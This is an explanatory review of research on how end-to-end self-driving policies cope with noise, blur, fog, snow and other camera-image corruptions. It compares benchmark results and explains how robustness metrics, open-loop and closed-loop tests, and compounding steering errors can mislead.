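# Robustness of end-to-end driving policies to perturbed camera images, and the effect of learned latent filters

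## What are end-to-end driving policies, and how is their robustness measured?

An end-to-end driving policy is a neural network that turns raw sensor input, mainly camera images, directly into steering and speed commands or a planned path for the next few seconds. Its robustness is how well it keeps driving when the images differ from those in its training data, for example because of sensor noise, fog, or an unfamiliar billboard by the road. Such changes to the camera input are called perturbations. Cars encounter them constantly on real roads, and the resulting errors are also evidence of which parts of an image the network depends on. One proposed remedy is the latent filter, a learned component or training objective that keeps the parts of the network's internal representation of the scene that are relevant to driving and removes the rest.

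In the older, modular design for a self-driving car, separate programs detect objects, predict their movement, plan a path and steer along it. Each program passes on output that a person can read, such as a list of boxes around nearby cars, which makes faults easy to trace. But in *End-to-end Autonomous Driving*, a survey of more than 270 papers, Chen, Wu and colleagues (2023) point out that engineers tune the programs for different goals (a detector for detection accuracy, a planner for safety and comfort) and that errors in one program carry into the next. An end-to-end policy passes learned features between its stages instead of readable outputs. Every stage is differentiable, so training can adjust all of them together to reduce the error in the final plan.

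Engineers who train a driving policy end to end give up control over what its features represent. In a modular car, the planner never receives the shape of a cloud, because no engineer gave it an input for one. An end-to-end policy can use that information, and only training can make the network ignore it. Modular cars also fail in fog, since their detectors are usually neural networks too, but an engineer can find which object the detector missed.

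### Two ways to train a policy

Imitation learning fits the policy to recordings of an expert driver. For each recorded situation s with expert action a, training reduces a loss ℓ(π(s), a), which measures how far the output of the policy π is from the expert's action. In 2016, Bojarski, Del Testa and colleagues at NVIDIA revived this decades-old idea with a deep network that mapped the image from a single front camera to a steering command (*End to End Learning for Self-Driving Cars*).

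The team's recordings, about 72 hours of driving, contained very few examples of a car returning to its lane, because human drivers seldom stray from it. A network trained only on these recordings slowly drifts off the road. The team therefore added images shifted and rotated away from the lane centre, and labelled each with the steering that would bring the car back within two seconds. Researchers call the general problem covariate shift. A policy's own small errors, which a perturbed image can trigger, carry it into situations that its training data lacks.

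Reinforcement learning trains a policy without an expert. The policy acts, the simulator returns a numerical reward at each step, and training favours actions that raise the return, which is the sum of the rewards over an episode (many algorithms give later rewards less weight). *CARLA* (Dosovitskiy, Ros and colleagues, 2017), which introduced the open-source city simulator of that name, used a reward with five terms. The reward increased with speed and distance gained towards the goal, and decreased with collision damage and overlap with the sidewalk or the opposite lane. Training ran for 10 million steps, or roughly 12 days of non-stop driving, which is little for reinforcement learning.

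Reinforcement learning works by trial and error, which includes crashing, so nearly all of this work happens in simulators. Chen and colleagues knew of no policy trained end to end by reinforcement learning that could compete with imitation. They suggested that the learning signal was probably too weak to train a deep vision network. Three years later, in *A Survey on End-to-End Autonomous Driving Training*, Xu, Cui and colleagues (2026) still recommend training a first policy by imitation, then using reinforcement learning to refine it towards long-run goals such as safety margins.

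Researchers now use both methods to train much larger models than NVIDIA's. In planners with shared perception, such as UniAD, one network learns to detect objects, map the road and plan using the same features. Vision-language-action models start from a large model pretrained on images and text and add a component that outputs driving actions. For example, *VECTOR-Drive* (2026) builds on the open model Qwen2.5-VL-3B. World-model agents, such as *AdaWM* (2025), also learn to predict how the scene will change after an action.

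Hu, Liu and colleagues (2025), in *Vision-Language-Action Models for Autonomous Driving*, expect the language-based models to cope better with distribution shift, a difference between training and driving conditions, because their pretraining data covers much more of the world. This is plausible, but checking it requires being clear about what a policy should do when its images change.

### What a robust policy should do

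How robustness is measured depends on how the perturbation affects the driving problem. Cosmetic perturbations, such as a change in the shape of the clouds or a slight increase in brightness, leave all the needed information in the image. The right action is unchanged, so the policy's output should stay the same.

Obscuring perturbations destroy information, as when dense fog hides the car ahead or mud covers part of the lens. No network can reliably recover what never reached the sensor, so the policy should slow down and leave more room rather than drive as it would with a clear image.

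Consequential perturbations change the correct action. For example, a wet road lengthens the braking distance, so the car has to brake earlier. A policy that drives exactly as it did on a dry road is failing, even though its output is steady.

A single rainstorm can do all of this at once by darkening the sky, hiding distant cars behind spray and making the road slippery. Severity also matters, because a light haze is cosmetic but gradually becomes obscuring as it thickens into fog.

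Experiments often fail to distinguish perturbations that should change how a car drives from those that only change how the image looks. A common test adds synthetic corruption, such as fog or noise, to the images from a recorded drive, then compares the policy's planned path with what the human driver did. Because the human had a clear view, a policy that slows down for the artificial fog departs from the recording and scores worse than one that continues at full speed.

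Simulators can have a related gap. The CARLA weather settings that Dosovitskiy and colleagues describe vary the sun, sky, clouds, fog, precipitation and puddles, which all change the image, but they don't include tyre grip. Rain that changes only the image tests how a policy responds to the look of a wet road, but not how it copes with the longer braking distance.

### Open-loop and closed-loop tests

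An open-loop test feeds recorded images to the policy and compares its output with the recorded drive, but the output never moves the car. Such tests take few resources to run and use real images. They usually use *nuScenes* (Caesar, Bankiti and colleagues, 2019), a dataset of 1,000 scenes, each 20 seconds long, recorded in Boston and Singapore with six cameras per car. Rain appears in 19.4 per cent of the annotated frames and night in 11.6 per cent.

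The dataset was built to test object detection and tracking, and it is less suited to testing planning. *NAVSIM* (Dauner et al., 2024) reports that about 75 per cent of the dataset's scenarios involve trivial straight driving. It also cites a small network that matched the best path errors of its day using only the car's own motion, with no camera input. The output of a policy that receives no images cannot change when the images do, so a test that measures only change in output would rate it as perfectly robust.

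In a closed-loop test, the policy's output moves the car, so each error changes the next image. This exposes faults that open-loop tests miss. *VISTA 2.0* (Amini, Wang and colleagues, 2021) gives an example with event cameras, which record changes in brightness instead of whole pictures. When the car turns, the entire scene moves across the sensor, so a network can infer the driver's current steering from that motion without using the road. Such a network appears to work when tested on a recording but fails catastrophically when it has to steer the car itself.

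Three closed-loop platforms matter most for the evidence on perturbed images:

- CARLA renders artificial towns from 3D models and lets the tester set weather, light and traffic. The original experiments trained policies in four weather conditions and held back two more, cloudy daytime and soft rain at sunset, for testing.
- Bench2Drive is a set of 220 routes in CARLA, five for each of 44 traffic scenarios. The routes are short, about 150 metres each according to *iPad* (2025), and each contains a safety-critical event.
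- VISTA works from real recordings. It finds the recorded frame nearest to the car's current position, projects it into three dimensions and renders it again from the car's new viewpoint. The pictures keep their photographic look, but the car has to stay near the recorded route.

NAVSIM falls between the two kinds of test. The policy plans once, from real images, and a simulator then follows that plan for four seconds while the other road users repeat their recorded movements. Dauner and colleagues also removed the easy scenes, which lowered the score for holding speed and direction constant from 79 per cent to 22 per cent. Because the policy receives no new images during the simulation, NAVSIM cannot measure how errors accumulate.

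### The scores

Path error, usually written L2, is the distance in metres between the planned position and the human driver's actual position, averaged over several moments in the next two or three seconds. In the nuScenes results that Hu and colleagues compile, UniAD has a path error of 0.44 metres after one second and 0.96 metres after three. Collision rate is the share of planned paths that would hit another road user in the recording. Research groups have computed both metrics slightly differently, so comparisons across papers are unreliable.

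NAVSIM's own score multiplies two gates by a weighted average:

PDM score = NC × DAC × (5·EP + 5·TTC + 2·C) / 12

NC measures whether the car avoids at-fault collisions, and DAC measures whether it stays in the drivable area. A serious failure of either sets the whole score to zero. EP measures progress along the route, TTC measures whether the time to collision stays safe, and C measures comfort.

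Closed-loop tests measure how the policy actually drives. Route completion is the percentage of the route the car covers. The driving score is route completion multiplied by a penalty factor for each infraction, averaged over routes. *Do Open-Loop Metrics Predict Closed-Loop Driving?* (Wang, Jiang and colleagues, 2026) lists the factors for Bench2Drive, including 0.60 for hitting a vehicle and 0.70 for running a red light. A car that finishes its route but commits each of these infractions once scores 100 × 0.60 × 0.70 = 42.

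Driving too slowly can also cost a factor of 0.70, which matters a great deal for perturbed images, because slowing down is the proper response to an obscured view. Bench2Drive has two scoring protocols, and only one of them puts this penalty into the driving score. The same planner, Hydra-NeXt, gets 65.89 with it and 73.86 under the other protocol, which also allows more time. (The benchmark's scoring has drawn a critique of its own, *Comfortably Stuck* (2026).)

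Wang and colleagues used published results to check how well path error and NAVSIM's score predict a planner's driving score. Across seven planners with both measurements, path error had a rank correlation of −0.36 with driving score, too weak to distinguish from chance. UniAD had the smallest path error of the seven and the second-worst driving score. NAVSIM's score was a far better predictor, with a correlation of 0.90 across eight planners. These samples are small and the results are for ordinary images, so they don't show whether a policy whose planned path shifts under noise will also crash more often under noise.

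### Sensitivity, and why the level matters too

To measure robustness, researchers compare a score on clean images with the same score on perturbed ones. Sensitivity is the relative change between them:

sensitivity = (clean score − perturbed score) / clean score

For errors such as L2, where lower is better, the sign flips.

In an invented example, fog lowers policy A's driving score from 90 to 60 and policy B's from 50 to 48. A loses 33 per cent of its score and B only 4 per cent, so B looks about eight times as robust if judged only by the drop. Yet A still scores 12 points higher in the fog. The foggy scores alone would also mislead, because they don't show that A has lost a third of its score and may lose more in thicker fog. A reader therefore needs both the drop and the score in fog. This is particularly important for latent filters, because a filter that discards too much information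 could turn a policy like A into one like B, and the smaller drop would be mistaken for an improvement.

Percentage changes can also mislead because they depend on the starting value. An extra 0.3 metres of path error is a 100 per cent increase from 0.3 metres, but only a 30 per cent increase from 1.0 metre. The problem is worse for return, because its zero point is arbitrary. If a perturbation cuts a policy's return from 200 to 100, the drop is 50 per cent. With a bonus of 1 per step over 300-step episodes, the same driving would have given returns of 500 and 400, a drop of 20 per cent.

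A single average over many perturbations also hides which of them lowered performance. In *Robustness Is a Function, Not a Number*, Mallak and Maalouf (2026) describe each of their VISTA tests by five factors (scene, season, weather, time of day and the kind of road users present) and change one, two or three of them from the training conditions. They report how much particular changes reduce the success rate, as well as the success rate that remains. With three factors changed, policies built on features from large pretrained vision models still succeeded more than 85 per cent of the time, while every policy without such features fell below 50 per cent.

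## How far do noise, blur and fog shift the planned path?

On nuScenes, heavy Gaussian noise moves the paths of several well-known planners about 20 to 45 centimetres further from the human driver's path and triples or quadruples their collision rates. Synthetic snow does at least as much harm, while fog and changes in brightness usually do less. These figures come from open-loop tests on artificially corrupted images.

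### How a corruption test works

The method of testing models on corrupted images comes from image recognition, where ImageNet-C, a corrupted copy of a standard photo collection, established it in 2019. Testers apply a library of image transformations to a dataset, each with a severity from 1 (mild) to 5 (severe). For example, *GraphWorld* (2026) describes nuScenes-C, which applies 27 types of corruption at five severities to the nuScenes validation images.

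The tester freezes the policy's weights, runs the policy on clean frames and scores its planned paths, then corrupts the same frames and repeats the test. The human driver's path also stays the same, so any change in the score comes from the corruption. In an image-only test, the car's speed and route instruction stay clean too, so the policy can still use them when the image is poor.

For additive Gaussian noise, with pixel values x scaled to run from 0 (black) to 1 (full brightness), the formula is:

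x′ = clip(x + ε), where ε ~ N(0, σ²)

The computer draws a new ε for every pixel and colour channel. "Clip" sets results below 0 to 0 and results above 1 to 1. A larger standard deviation σ makes the noise stronger. *GWMDriveVLA* (2026), a benchmark for vision-language-action models, uses σ = 25/255, or about 0.1. At that σ, a mid-grey pixel of 128 on the 0 to 255 scale ends up between 103 and 153 about two-thirds of the time.

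Salt-and-pepper noise, which many libraries call impulse noise, replaces a random share p of the pixels with pure black or pure white:

x′ = 0 with probability p/2, 1 with probability p/2, and x otherwise

Gaussian noise disturbs nearly every pixel a little. Salt-and-pepper noise leaves most pixels exactly right and destroys the rest.

Blur replaces each pixel with an average of its neighbours. For motion blur, *GWMDriveVLA* averages along a horizontal line of 15 pixels. Its other corruptions are a Gaussian blur of radius 4, halved brightness and heavy JPEG compression (quality 10). The benchmark corrupts every image a model receives, including all 12 frames that AutoVLA takes in; corrupting only the newest frame would leave 11 clean ones.

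Severity levels for noise, blur and fog have no common unit. Level 5 fog and level 5 noise are the strongest settings someone chose for each, so any finding that noise is worse than fog depends on those choices.

### Six planners on nuScenes

*Coordinating Perception and Planning for Test-Time Adaptation in End-to-End Driving* (Fang, Cui and colleagues, 2026) has the widest recent set of matched scores. The team needed a baseline for a method that updates planners while they run, so it ran the released weights of six planners on nuScenes with each visual corruption at severity 5.

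Each cell below gives the path error in metres, then the collision rate in per cent. Both are measured without adaptation and averaged over horizons of one, two and three seconds.

| Planner | Clean | Gaussian noise | Fog | Snow | Brightness | Physical |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| ST-P3 | 3.28 / 1.61 | 5.29 / 5.13 | 5.77 / 5.38 | 7.69 / 6.58 | 4.06 / 2.42 | 3.94 / 3.08 |
| UniAD | 0.94 / 0.29 | 1.38 / 0.95 | 1.03 / 0.32 | 1.18 / 0.97 | 0.98 / 0.33 | 1.68 / 1.30 |
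| DistillDrive | 0.58 / 0.07 | 0.80 / 0.31 | 0.63 / 0.12 | 0.97 / 0.44 | 0.60 / 0.12 | 1.14 / 0.77 |
| DiffusionDrive | 0.57 / 0.08 | 0.77 / 0.29 | 0.62 / 0.12 | 1.03 / 0.40 | 0.75 / 0.20 | 1.00 / 0.26 |
| CoIRL-AD | 0.63 / 0.18 | 0.65 / 0.25 | 0.64 / 0.36 | 0.64 / 0.53 | 0.66 / 0.26 | 0.63 / 0.19 |
| SparseDrive | 1.13 / 0.30* | 1.50 / 1.30* | 0.63 / 0.12 | 0.85 / 0.49 | 0.82 / 0.20 | 1.26 / 0.76 |

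*Different scoring protocol from the rest of the row.

Gaussian noise raises UniAD's path error by 47 per cent, from 0.94 to 1.38. Its collision rate, the share of plans that hit something, rises from 0.29 to 0.95 per cent, which is 3.3 times as high. Path error alone therefore understates how much the noise increases collisions.

CoIRL-AD shows most clearly that the collision rate can rise sharply when path error barely changes. Snow raises its path error only from 0.63 to 0.64 metres but almost triples its collision rate, from 0.18 to 0.53 per cent.

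Path error understates the danger because it ignores direction and context. A plan that drifts 40 centimetres towards a parked lorry gets the same score as one that drifts the same distance into an empty lane. Path error also weights every frame equally, but collisions happen in the few frames where the car has little clearance, and a corruption can cause large errors in those frames without changing the average much.

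The collision ratios are less reliable than they look because they rest on few collisions. The nuScenes validation set has 6,019 samples, so UniAD's rates correspond to about 17 colliding plans on clean images and 57 on noisy ones. For DistillDrive, the counts are about 4 and 19. That rise is good evidence that noise causes harm, but the clean count is too small to give a good estimate of how much.

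A smaller test by Fang and colleagues shows how much collision rates can vary. They trained SparseDrive only on Boston data, then tested it on Singapore scenes with strong interaction between road users, which make up less than 5 per cent of the Singapore test data. The collision rate was 1.15 per cent on clean images, 1.40 per cent in snow, 0.51 per cent in fog and 0.19 per cent with altered brightness. The five-sixths drop with altered brightness is much more likely to come from different outcomes in a handful of frames than from safer driving.

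### Fog, snow and brightness compared

Fog barely affects UniAD in these tests. Path error rises by about 10 per cent, to 1.03 metres, and the collision rate rises from 0.29 to 0.32 per cent, which means about two more plans end in a collision. Brightness has a similarly small effect. Snow is far worse, and the results again show that a lower path error doesn't guarantee fewer collisions. UniAD's path is closer to the human's in snow than in Gaussian noise (1.18 against 1.38 metres), yet its collision rate is slightly higher (0.97 against 0.95 per cent). All five planners with comparable scores collide more often in snow than in noise.

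One plausible reason is that noise and snow add sharp detail that isn't in the scene, which can hide the edges of a car or create false ones. Fog mostly lowers contrast and leaves nearby edges in place. Low contrast can still degrade planning, however. When Fang and colleagues raised a contrast corruption over ten frames and lowered it over the next ten, UniAD's path error reached 1.24 metres and its collision rate 0.61 per cent. ST-P3, the oldest of the six, also does worse in fog than in noise.

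The physical column combines motion blur with random errors in the car's GPS position (standard deviation 1 metre) and heading (2 degrees), so it doesn't test image damage alone. It gives UniAD its worst scores in the table, but UniAD's score already reaches 1.62 metres when the position error is only 0.2 metres and the heading error half a degree. Much of the damage may therefore come from the errors in position and heading, and the combined score can't separate their effect from that of the blur.

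SparseDrive's starred scores measure error at the end of each horizon, and only on frames followed by a full three seconds of recording. Its clean error of 1.13 metres and foggy error of 0.63 are therefore not comparable, and the gap between them is not evidence that fog nearly halves the error. A separate ablation by Fang and colleagues gives SparseDrive errors of 0.36, 0.73 and 1.25 metres at the three horizons under the same noise. Their average, 0.78 metres, seems to match the protocol of the other columns and is about half the starred score.

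### The same noise on NAVSIM

Fang and colleagues also ran seven planners on NAVSIM. These are the PDM scores out of 100, again with severity-5 Gaussian noise and no adaptation.

| Planner | Clean | Noisy | Drop |
|---|---|---|---|
| GoalFlow | 91.4 | 88.1 | 3.3 |
| WoTE | 89.9 | 79.7 | 10.2 |
| MeanFuser | 89.0 | 75.5 | 13.5 |
| DriveLaW | 89.0 | 79.1 | 9.9 |
| LTF | 88.8 | 75.3 | 13.5 |
| DiffusionDrive | 88.0 | 78.1 | 9.9 |
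| DriveVLA-W0 | 87.1 | 86.1 | 1.0 |

The gap between the best and worst planners is 4.3 points on clean images and almost 13 on noisy ones. DriveVLA-W0, a vision-language-action model, ranks last on clean images but second on noisy ones, so a ranking on clean images is a poor guide to which planner to use with a noisy camera.

The planners also fail in different ways. DiffusionDrive mostly stays on the road under the noise, but its score for avoiding at-fault collisions falls from 99.2 to 90.4 and its time-to-collision score from 94.8 to 80.0. LTF loses more from leaving the drivable area (its score falls from 97.1 to 89.5) and from making less progress (83.0 to 71.2). DriveVLA-W0's collision score doesn't fall.

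DriveVLA-W0, which has language pretraining, and GoalFlow, a planner that generates paths towards a chosen goal point, are both relatively robust. The seven systems differ in too many respects for this comparison to show whether language pretraining is the reason for DriveVLA-W0's result.

### RobustE2E: perception collapses, the path moves less

*RobustE2E* (Jiang, Wang et al., 2024) is an earlier benchmark with 17 corruptions, grouped into noise, blur, weather and digital distortions such as JPEG compression. Each has five severities, giving 85 settings, though the paper reports 80. The benchmark applies these corruptions to only two of its four driving systems, UniAD and ST-P3. It tests the other two, an agent in CARLA and a toy car, with adversarial attacks, which are changes computed to fool the network.

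All four groups of distortions moved UniAD's path by a similar amount. Its error rose from 1.08 metres to between 1.27 (digital) and 1.32 (weather), or about 17 to 22 per cent. Its tracking of other road users deteriorated much more. The tracking score, AMOTA, fell from 0.576 to 0.197 under digital distortions, a loss of about two-thirds, and to 0.093 under blur, a loss of about five-sixths. UniAD therefore kept planning roughly the same path after losing track of most of the traffic. That path may still be fine on an easy road, and some planners also use the car's own motion, which image distortions don't affect.

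The collision rates separate the groups better. They were 0.79 per cent for weather, 0.77 for blur, 0.31 for noise and 0.24 for digital distortions. The rate for clean images was 0.00 per cent, so the increases can't be expressed as ratios.

The order was different for ST-P3. Noise raised its path error from 1.58 to 4.07 metres, blur to 3.28, digital distortions to 2.50 and weather to 2.26. Ordinary noise did more damage than any of the five standard adversarial attacks, though their strengths may not be comparable. Jiang and colleagues conclude that noise and weather are the most harmful groups overall, but their results support this only loosely. Weather was the least harmful group for ST-P3 on both path error and collisions, and blur caused more than twice as many collisions as noise for UniAD.

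They also argue that UniAD is more robust than ST-P3 because it performs more tasks, such as tracking, mapping and motion forecasting, which can compensate for each other's errors. Comparing two planners that differ in many other ways can't establish this. Later results from Fang and colleagues also complicate the explanation, because CoIRL-AD has the steadiest path of their six planners even though its imitation branch has no trained perception output of that kind. CoIRL-AD's collision rate rises in snow, which suggests that a steady path may not be the right goal.

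### RoboDriveBench and the language-based planners

RoboDriveBench extends such tests to planners built on vision-language models. In *RoboDriveVLM*, Liao, Qi and colleagues (2025) corrupted nuScenes validation data in six ways, at three severities each, with 5,689 frames per corruption. They corrupted the LiDAR data to match in every condition except darkness, but most of the planners they compared use only cameras. Five further tests corrupt the text instructions that the vision-language models receive.

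A language-based planner writes its path as text, and sometimes the text contains no usable path. An ordinary average leaves those frames out, which flatters the model. Liao and colleagues therefore add a penalty:

MCL2 = (corrupted path error / clean path error) × (1 + invalid plans / all plans)

They compute a matching score, MCC, for collisions. The penalty hardly matters in the image tests because even the worst model produced only about 60 invalid plans per run.

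The table gives path error in metres and collision rate in per cent, averaged over the three severities, for the camera-based planners.

| Planner | Clean | Dark | Bright | Snow | Fog | Rain | Motion |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| UniAD | 0.66 / 0.13 | 0.84 / 0.35 | 0.82 / 0.52 | 1.05 / 0.69 | 0.81 / 0.56 | 0.91 / 0.59 | 1.18 / 1.18 |
| VAD | 0.72 / 0.22 | 0.77 / 0.45 | 0.74 / 0.32 | 1.11 / 0.89 | 0.75 / 0.30 | 0.81 / 0.53 | 0.96 / 0.62 |
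| DriveVLM | 0.69 / 0.29 | 0.85 / 0.50 | 0.81 / 0.45 | 0.86 / 0.49 | 0.81 / 0.44 | 0.77 / 0.46 | 0.77 / 0.38 |
| OpenEMMA | 0.95 / 0.58 | 1.09 / 0.55 | 1.08 / 0.53 | 1.10 / 0.58 | 1.08 / 0.57 | 1.09 / 0.57 | 1.09 / 0.54 |
| RoboDriveVLM, cameras only | 0.43 / 0.18 | 0.65 / 0.31 | 0.56 / 0.26 | 0.49 / 0.21 | 0.62 / 0.29 | 0.52 / 0.21 | 0.53 / 0.22 |

Liao and colleagues conclude that the language-based planners are more robust to damaged images, which is consistent with what Hu and colleagues expected from broad pretraining. The collision rates give this conclusion some support. UniAD's rate rises ninefold under motion blur, while no language-based planner's rate doubles under any of the six corruptions.

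Darkness, however, raises path error by 51 per cent for the camera-only RoboDriveVLM and 27 per cent for UniAD, and fog also raises it more for RoboDriveVLM. The collision ratios partly reflect how often each model collides without perturbation. In fog, UniAD and OpenEMMA collide almost equally often (0.56 and 0.57 per cent), but without fog their ratios are 0.13 and 0.58 per cent, so only UniAD appears sensitive to fog.

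OpenEMMA's path error barely changes, staying between 1.07 and 1.11 metres for every corruption at every severity, from light drizzle to near darkness. The model also receives five seconds of the car's speed and curvature, so it may be making little use of the image. The team rebuilt DriveVLM and OpenEMMA on a shared base model, so the two models' scores may not apply to the original systems.

Averaging over severities can hide a sharp rise in error at the highest severity. The full version of RoboDriveVLM, which adds LiDAR and radar, has a path error of 0.39 metres in mild darkness, 0.40 in moderate darkness and 0.91 in the strongest, for an average of 0.57. The error rose in the strongest darkness even though the LiDAR data were undamaged in all three cases.

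### Where the studies disagree

The studies agree most closely on snow. Fang and colleagues and Liao and colleagues both found it the most harmful weather overlay for UniAD, and it was the worst of all six corruptions for VAD. The planners may never have learned to handle it, since the nuScenes recordings contain plenty of rain and night driving but little if any snow.

Two studies disagree sharply on how much fog raises UniAD's collision rate. Fang and colleagues find that fog at full severity raises it by a tenth. Liao and colleagues find that it more than quadruples, even though their figure averages mild, medium and heavy fog. The two teams generated their fog differently, and Liao and colleagues add a grey mask over the image. The collision rate of the planner in *GraphWorld* hardly varies with the type of weather. It is 0.17 per cent in snow and fog, and 0.16 per cent in rain.

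Studies also differ on how much Gaussian noise matters. *FlowAD* (Guo, Yang and colleagues, 2026) compares SparseDrive with a new planner that adds a model of how the scene appears to flow past the moving car. In that comparison, noise raises SparseDrive's path error from 0.58 to 0.60 metres, or 3 per cent. In the ablation by Fang and colleagues, noise raises it from roughly 0.6 to 0.78 metres, or about a quarter.

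The most likely explanation is that Guo and colleagues used much weaker noise, but they don't report its strength, and the heading above the results reads "GaussianBlur Noise" although the text describes Gaussian noise. The path error of their own planner, FlowAD, rises from 0.52 to 0.53 metres. They take this as a sign of greater robustness, but the scores are rounded to the nearest centimetre, so FlowAD's one-centimetre increase and SparseDrive's two-centimetre increase could be the same size before rounding. Their other measure, the number of frames before the plan comes within half a metre of the human's, rises by 0.05 for FlowAD and 0.04 for SparseDrive. Random errors of up to 5 per cent in the camera calibration and the car's position did more harm than the noise, raising SparseDrive's path error to 0.65 metres.

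Studies report different path errors for UniAD even on undamaged nuScenes images. Liao and colleagues report 0.66 metres, Fang and colleagues 0.94 and Jiang and colleagues 1.08. This spread of 0.42 metres is almost as large as the effect of severity-5 noise, so only the change between matched runs is very informative.

### How closely an overlay resembles real weather

Real fog thickens with distance. The standard physical model mixes the true colour J of each point with the colour A of the fog:

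I = J·t + A·(1 − t), where t = exp(−β·d)

In fog of density β, an object at distance d keeps a fraction e^(−βd) of its contrast. With β = 0.02 per metre, a car 10 metres away keeps 82 per cent of its contrast, while one 100 metres away keeps 14 per cent. A uniform 50 per cent grey mask halves the contrast of both cars, which is too much for the near one and too little for the far one. The planned path covers only about three seconds, so nearby objects matter most, and such a mask may exaggerate the effect of moderate fog.

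In RoboDriveBench, the LiDAR versions of rain and snow come from a physics-based simulator, but the camera versions are layers blended over the image. The rain layer adds streaks but no reflections on the wet road or spray behind lorries. The "motion" corruption zooms the image, which resembles the blur of driving straight ahead more than that of a turn. The Gaussian noise is equally strong in bright and dark areas, while real sensor noise varies with the light.

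Overlays are most faithful when the real problem is itself a layer in front of the scene. *PriorEye* (2026) tests planners with fingerprints and handprints on the lens. It adds the brightness of a handprint to the image and blends in the other marks by transparency:

x′ = (1 − α)·x + α·o

where o is the colour of the mark and α its opacity. A smear on a real lens works in much the same way, although it also scatters light from headlamps and the sun.

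These benchmarks give good evidence of how much a planner depends on clean images. They give much weaker evidence of how it would plan in real fog or snow, because none of them tests the same planner in those conditions at matching density.

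## Do errors on perturbed images lead to worse driving?

Errors on perturbed images usually lead to worse driving, but the size of the error on single images is a poor predictor of how much worse. That depends more on whether the errors keep pushing the car the same way and whether the policy can recover once the car is out of place. In simulation, heavy Gaussian noise lowered the driving scores of four of five recent planners by between 23 and 51 per cent. On a real street, a small steering network finished its route under Gaussian noise at full severity but failed under moderate JPEG compression.

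### How an error grows or fades

Suppose a car is travelling at 10 metres per second (36 km/h) and noise makes the policy turn the front wheels one degree too far to the left. If the error lasts one second, an ordinary car ends up about 30 centimetres left of its line and points almost 4 degrees off course. If it lasts two seconds, the car ends up 1.3 metres off, enough to cross the edge of most lanes. Doubling the time roughly quadruples the distance because the car keeps turning further away from its line.

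An error can move the car to a position from which the training data contains few or no images of the lane. Because of this covariate shift, the policy's next error may be larger and may take the car even further from the positions covered in training.

If the same one-degree error lasts only a tenth of a second, the car points less than half a degree off course and drifts about 6 centimetres over the next second. The following frames show the car slightly left of its intended path, and a competent policy steers it back.

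A simple model captures the difference. Let e be the car's sideways offset at each step, b the error that the policy adds, and a the share of the old offset that remains after the policy's correction:

e(t+1) = a·e(t) + b(t)

With a = 0.9, the policy removes a tenth of the offset at each step. If one bad frame adds 5 centimetres, less than 2 centimetres remain after ten steps. Independent random errors with a standard deviation σ of 5 centimetres partly cancel, and the car wanders around its line with a standard deviation of σ/√(1 − a²), or about 11 centimetres. But a constant push b of 5 centimetres takes the car b/(1 − a), or 50 centimetres, off its line. An open-loop test that averages squared errors would give the random errors and the constant push the same score.

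The correction can also weaken as the car moves away from familiar positions. If a rises to 1.1, the offset grows by 10% at each step, so an offset of 5 centimetres passes 85 centimetres after 30 steps even without further noise. A modest bias can therefore be dangerous if it moves the car to positions where the policy no longer corrects the offset.

Gaussian noise may cause a lasting error rather than harmless random ones, even though the computer redraws the noise for every frame. A network may respond to fresh noise in the same way each time, for example by always steering slightly left when the image is grainy. A raindrop on the lens makes a lasting error even more likely because it stays in place for many frames.

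In *Shift & Drift*, Canevaro, Yu and colleagues (2026) added errors to the car's controls that persisted from one step to the next. Planners trained by imitation drifted persistently, while a planner trained by reinforcement learning degraded more gracefully. Trial and error may have taught it to recover from its own mistakes, but one such planner is weak evidence. The test also covers only errors in control, because these planners receive lists of nearby objects instead of images.

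*Model-Based Policy Adaptation for Closed-Loop End-to-end Autonomous Driving* (Lin, Zhang and colleagues, 2025) describes cascading errors as a frequent problem for camera-based models, even when open-loop results are strong. Cleaner images may not be enough to stop these errors, since *BridgeSim* (Zhao, Wang and colleagues, 2026) found that correcting the shift in the images did not by itself prevent closed-loop failure.

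### Lane keeping in two simulators

The broadest closed-loop comparison of image perturbations uses a much simpler policy than the planners on nuScenes. Lambertenghi, Leonhard and Stocco (2025), in *Benchmarking Image Perturbations for Testing Automated Driving Assistance Systems*, collected 38 kinds of perturbation from the literature and kept 32 that left the road recognisable. They applied these to DAVE-2, a small network based on NVIDIA's 2016 design, which controlled both steering and throttle in this study.

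The team trained the network separately for two simulators, Udacity and Donkey Car. In each simulator, the network drove ten roads at five intensities of each perturbation, for a total of 50 drives per perturbation. A drive failed if the car left the road or took longer than 200 seconds. With clean images, the network completed every road.

The team also measured errors on individual images, but with a different network, SegFormer, which labels each pixel as road, vehicle and so on. Its score is the overlap between its labels and the correct ones, with 1 being perfect. The table gives averages over the five intensities.

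| Perturbation | SegFormer overlap | Udacity drives completed | Donkey Car drives completed |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | 0.66 | 100% | 100% |
| Gaussian noise | 0.43 | 86% | 98% |
| Impulse noise | 0.41 | 96% | 100% |
| Poisson noise | 0.50 | 100% | 98% |
| Motion blur | 0.63 | 84% | 94% |
| Fog | 0.56 | 54% | 90% |
| Snow | 0.64 | 30% | 96% |
| Contrast | 0.66 | 90% | 52% |
| False colour | 0.50 | 24% | 82% |

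Snow hardly affected SegFormer but made DAVE-2 fail 70 per cent of its drives in the Udacity simulator. Impulse noise affected SegFormer much more but caused few DAVE-2 failures. We can't conclude from this that image-level errors don't predict crashes, because the two sets of results come from different networks tested on different images. DAVE-2 may simply be bad at handling snow. Testing the prediction would require measuring both image-level errors and crashes on the same policy, which this benchmark doesn't do.

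The same kind of image damage can have very different consequences in two closed-loop simulators. Lambertenghi and colleagues suggest that differences in physics explain much of the gap. Udacity moves the car through wheel friction, whereas Donkey Car calculates its position directly from the commands. The training images also differed, so the two copies of DAVE-2 may have learned different weaknesses.

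Completion rates don't capture all of the harm. Those in the table show no harm from Poisson noise, a grain that varies with brightness, but the noise made the car drive about twice as fast, when a poor image is a reason to slow down. The average time for a completed drive fell from 97 to 50 seconds in Udacity and from 102 to 52 in Donkey Car. The car's sideways wobble also more than tripled in both simulators. Noise that looks random can therefore cause a lasting bias, in this case in the throttle.

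Other perturbations slowed the cars down. With increased colour saturation, 27 of the 50 Donkey Car drives failed, all by running out of time. Under Gaussian noise in Udacity, the cars that finished wobbled about 16 times as much as with clean images.

### The PerturbationDrive library

The team released PerturbationDrive, software that alters each camera frame from the simulator before the policy receives it. *PerturbationDrive* (Leonhard, Lambertenghi and Stocco, 2026) describes an extended version that also works with CARLA.

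Severity levels have no common unit, a problem the library partly solves. For each static effect, three people increased the strength until they could no longer tell from the image how to drive. The team set the maximum just below that point and divided the range into five equal steps. A person could still drive from the strongest images, so a failure there suggests a fault in the policy rather than missing information. The same level may still be harder for a network under one effect than under another, because the network may rely on details that people ignore.

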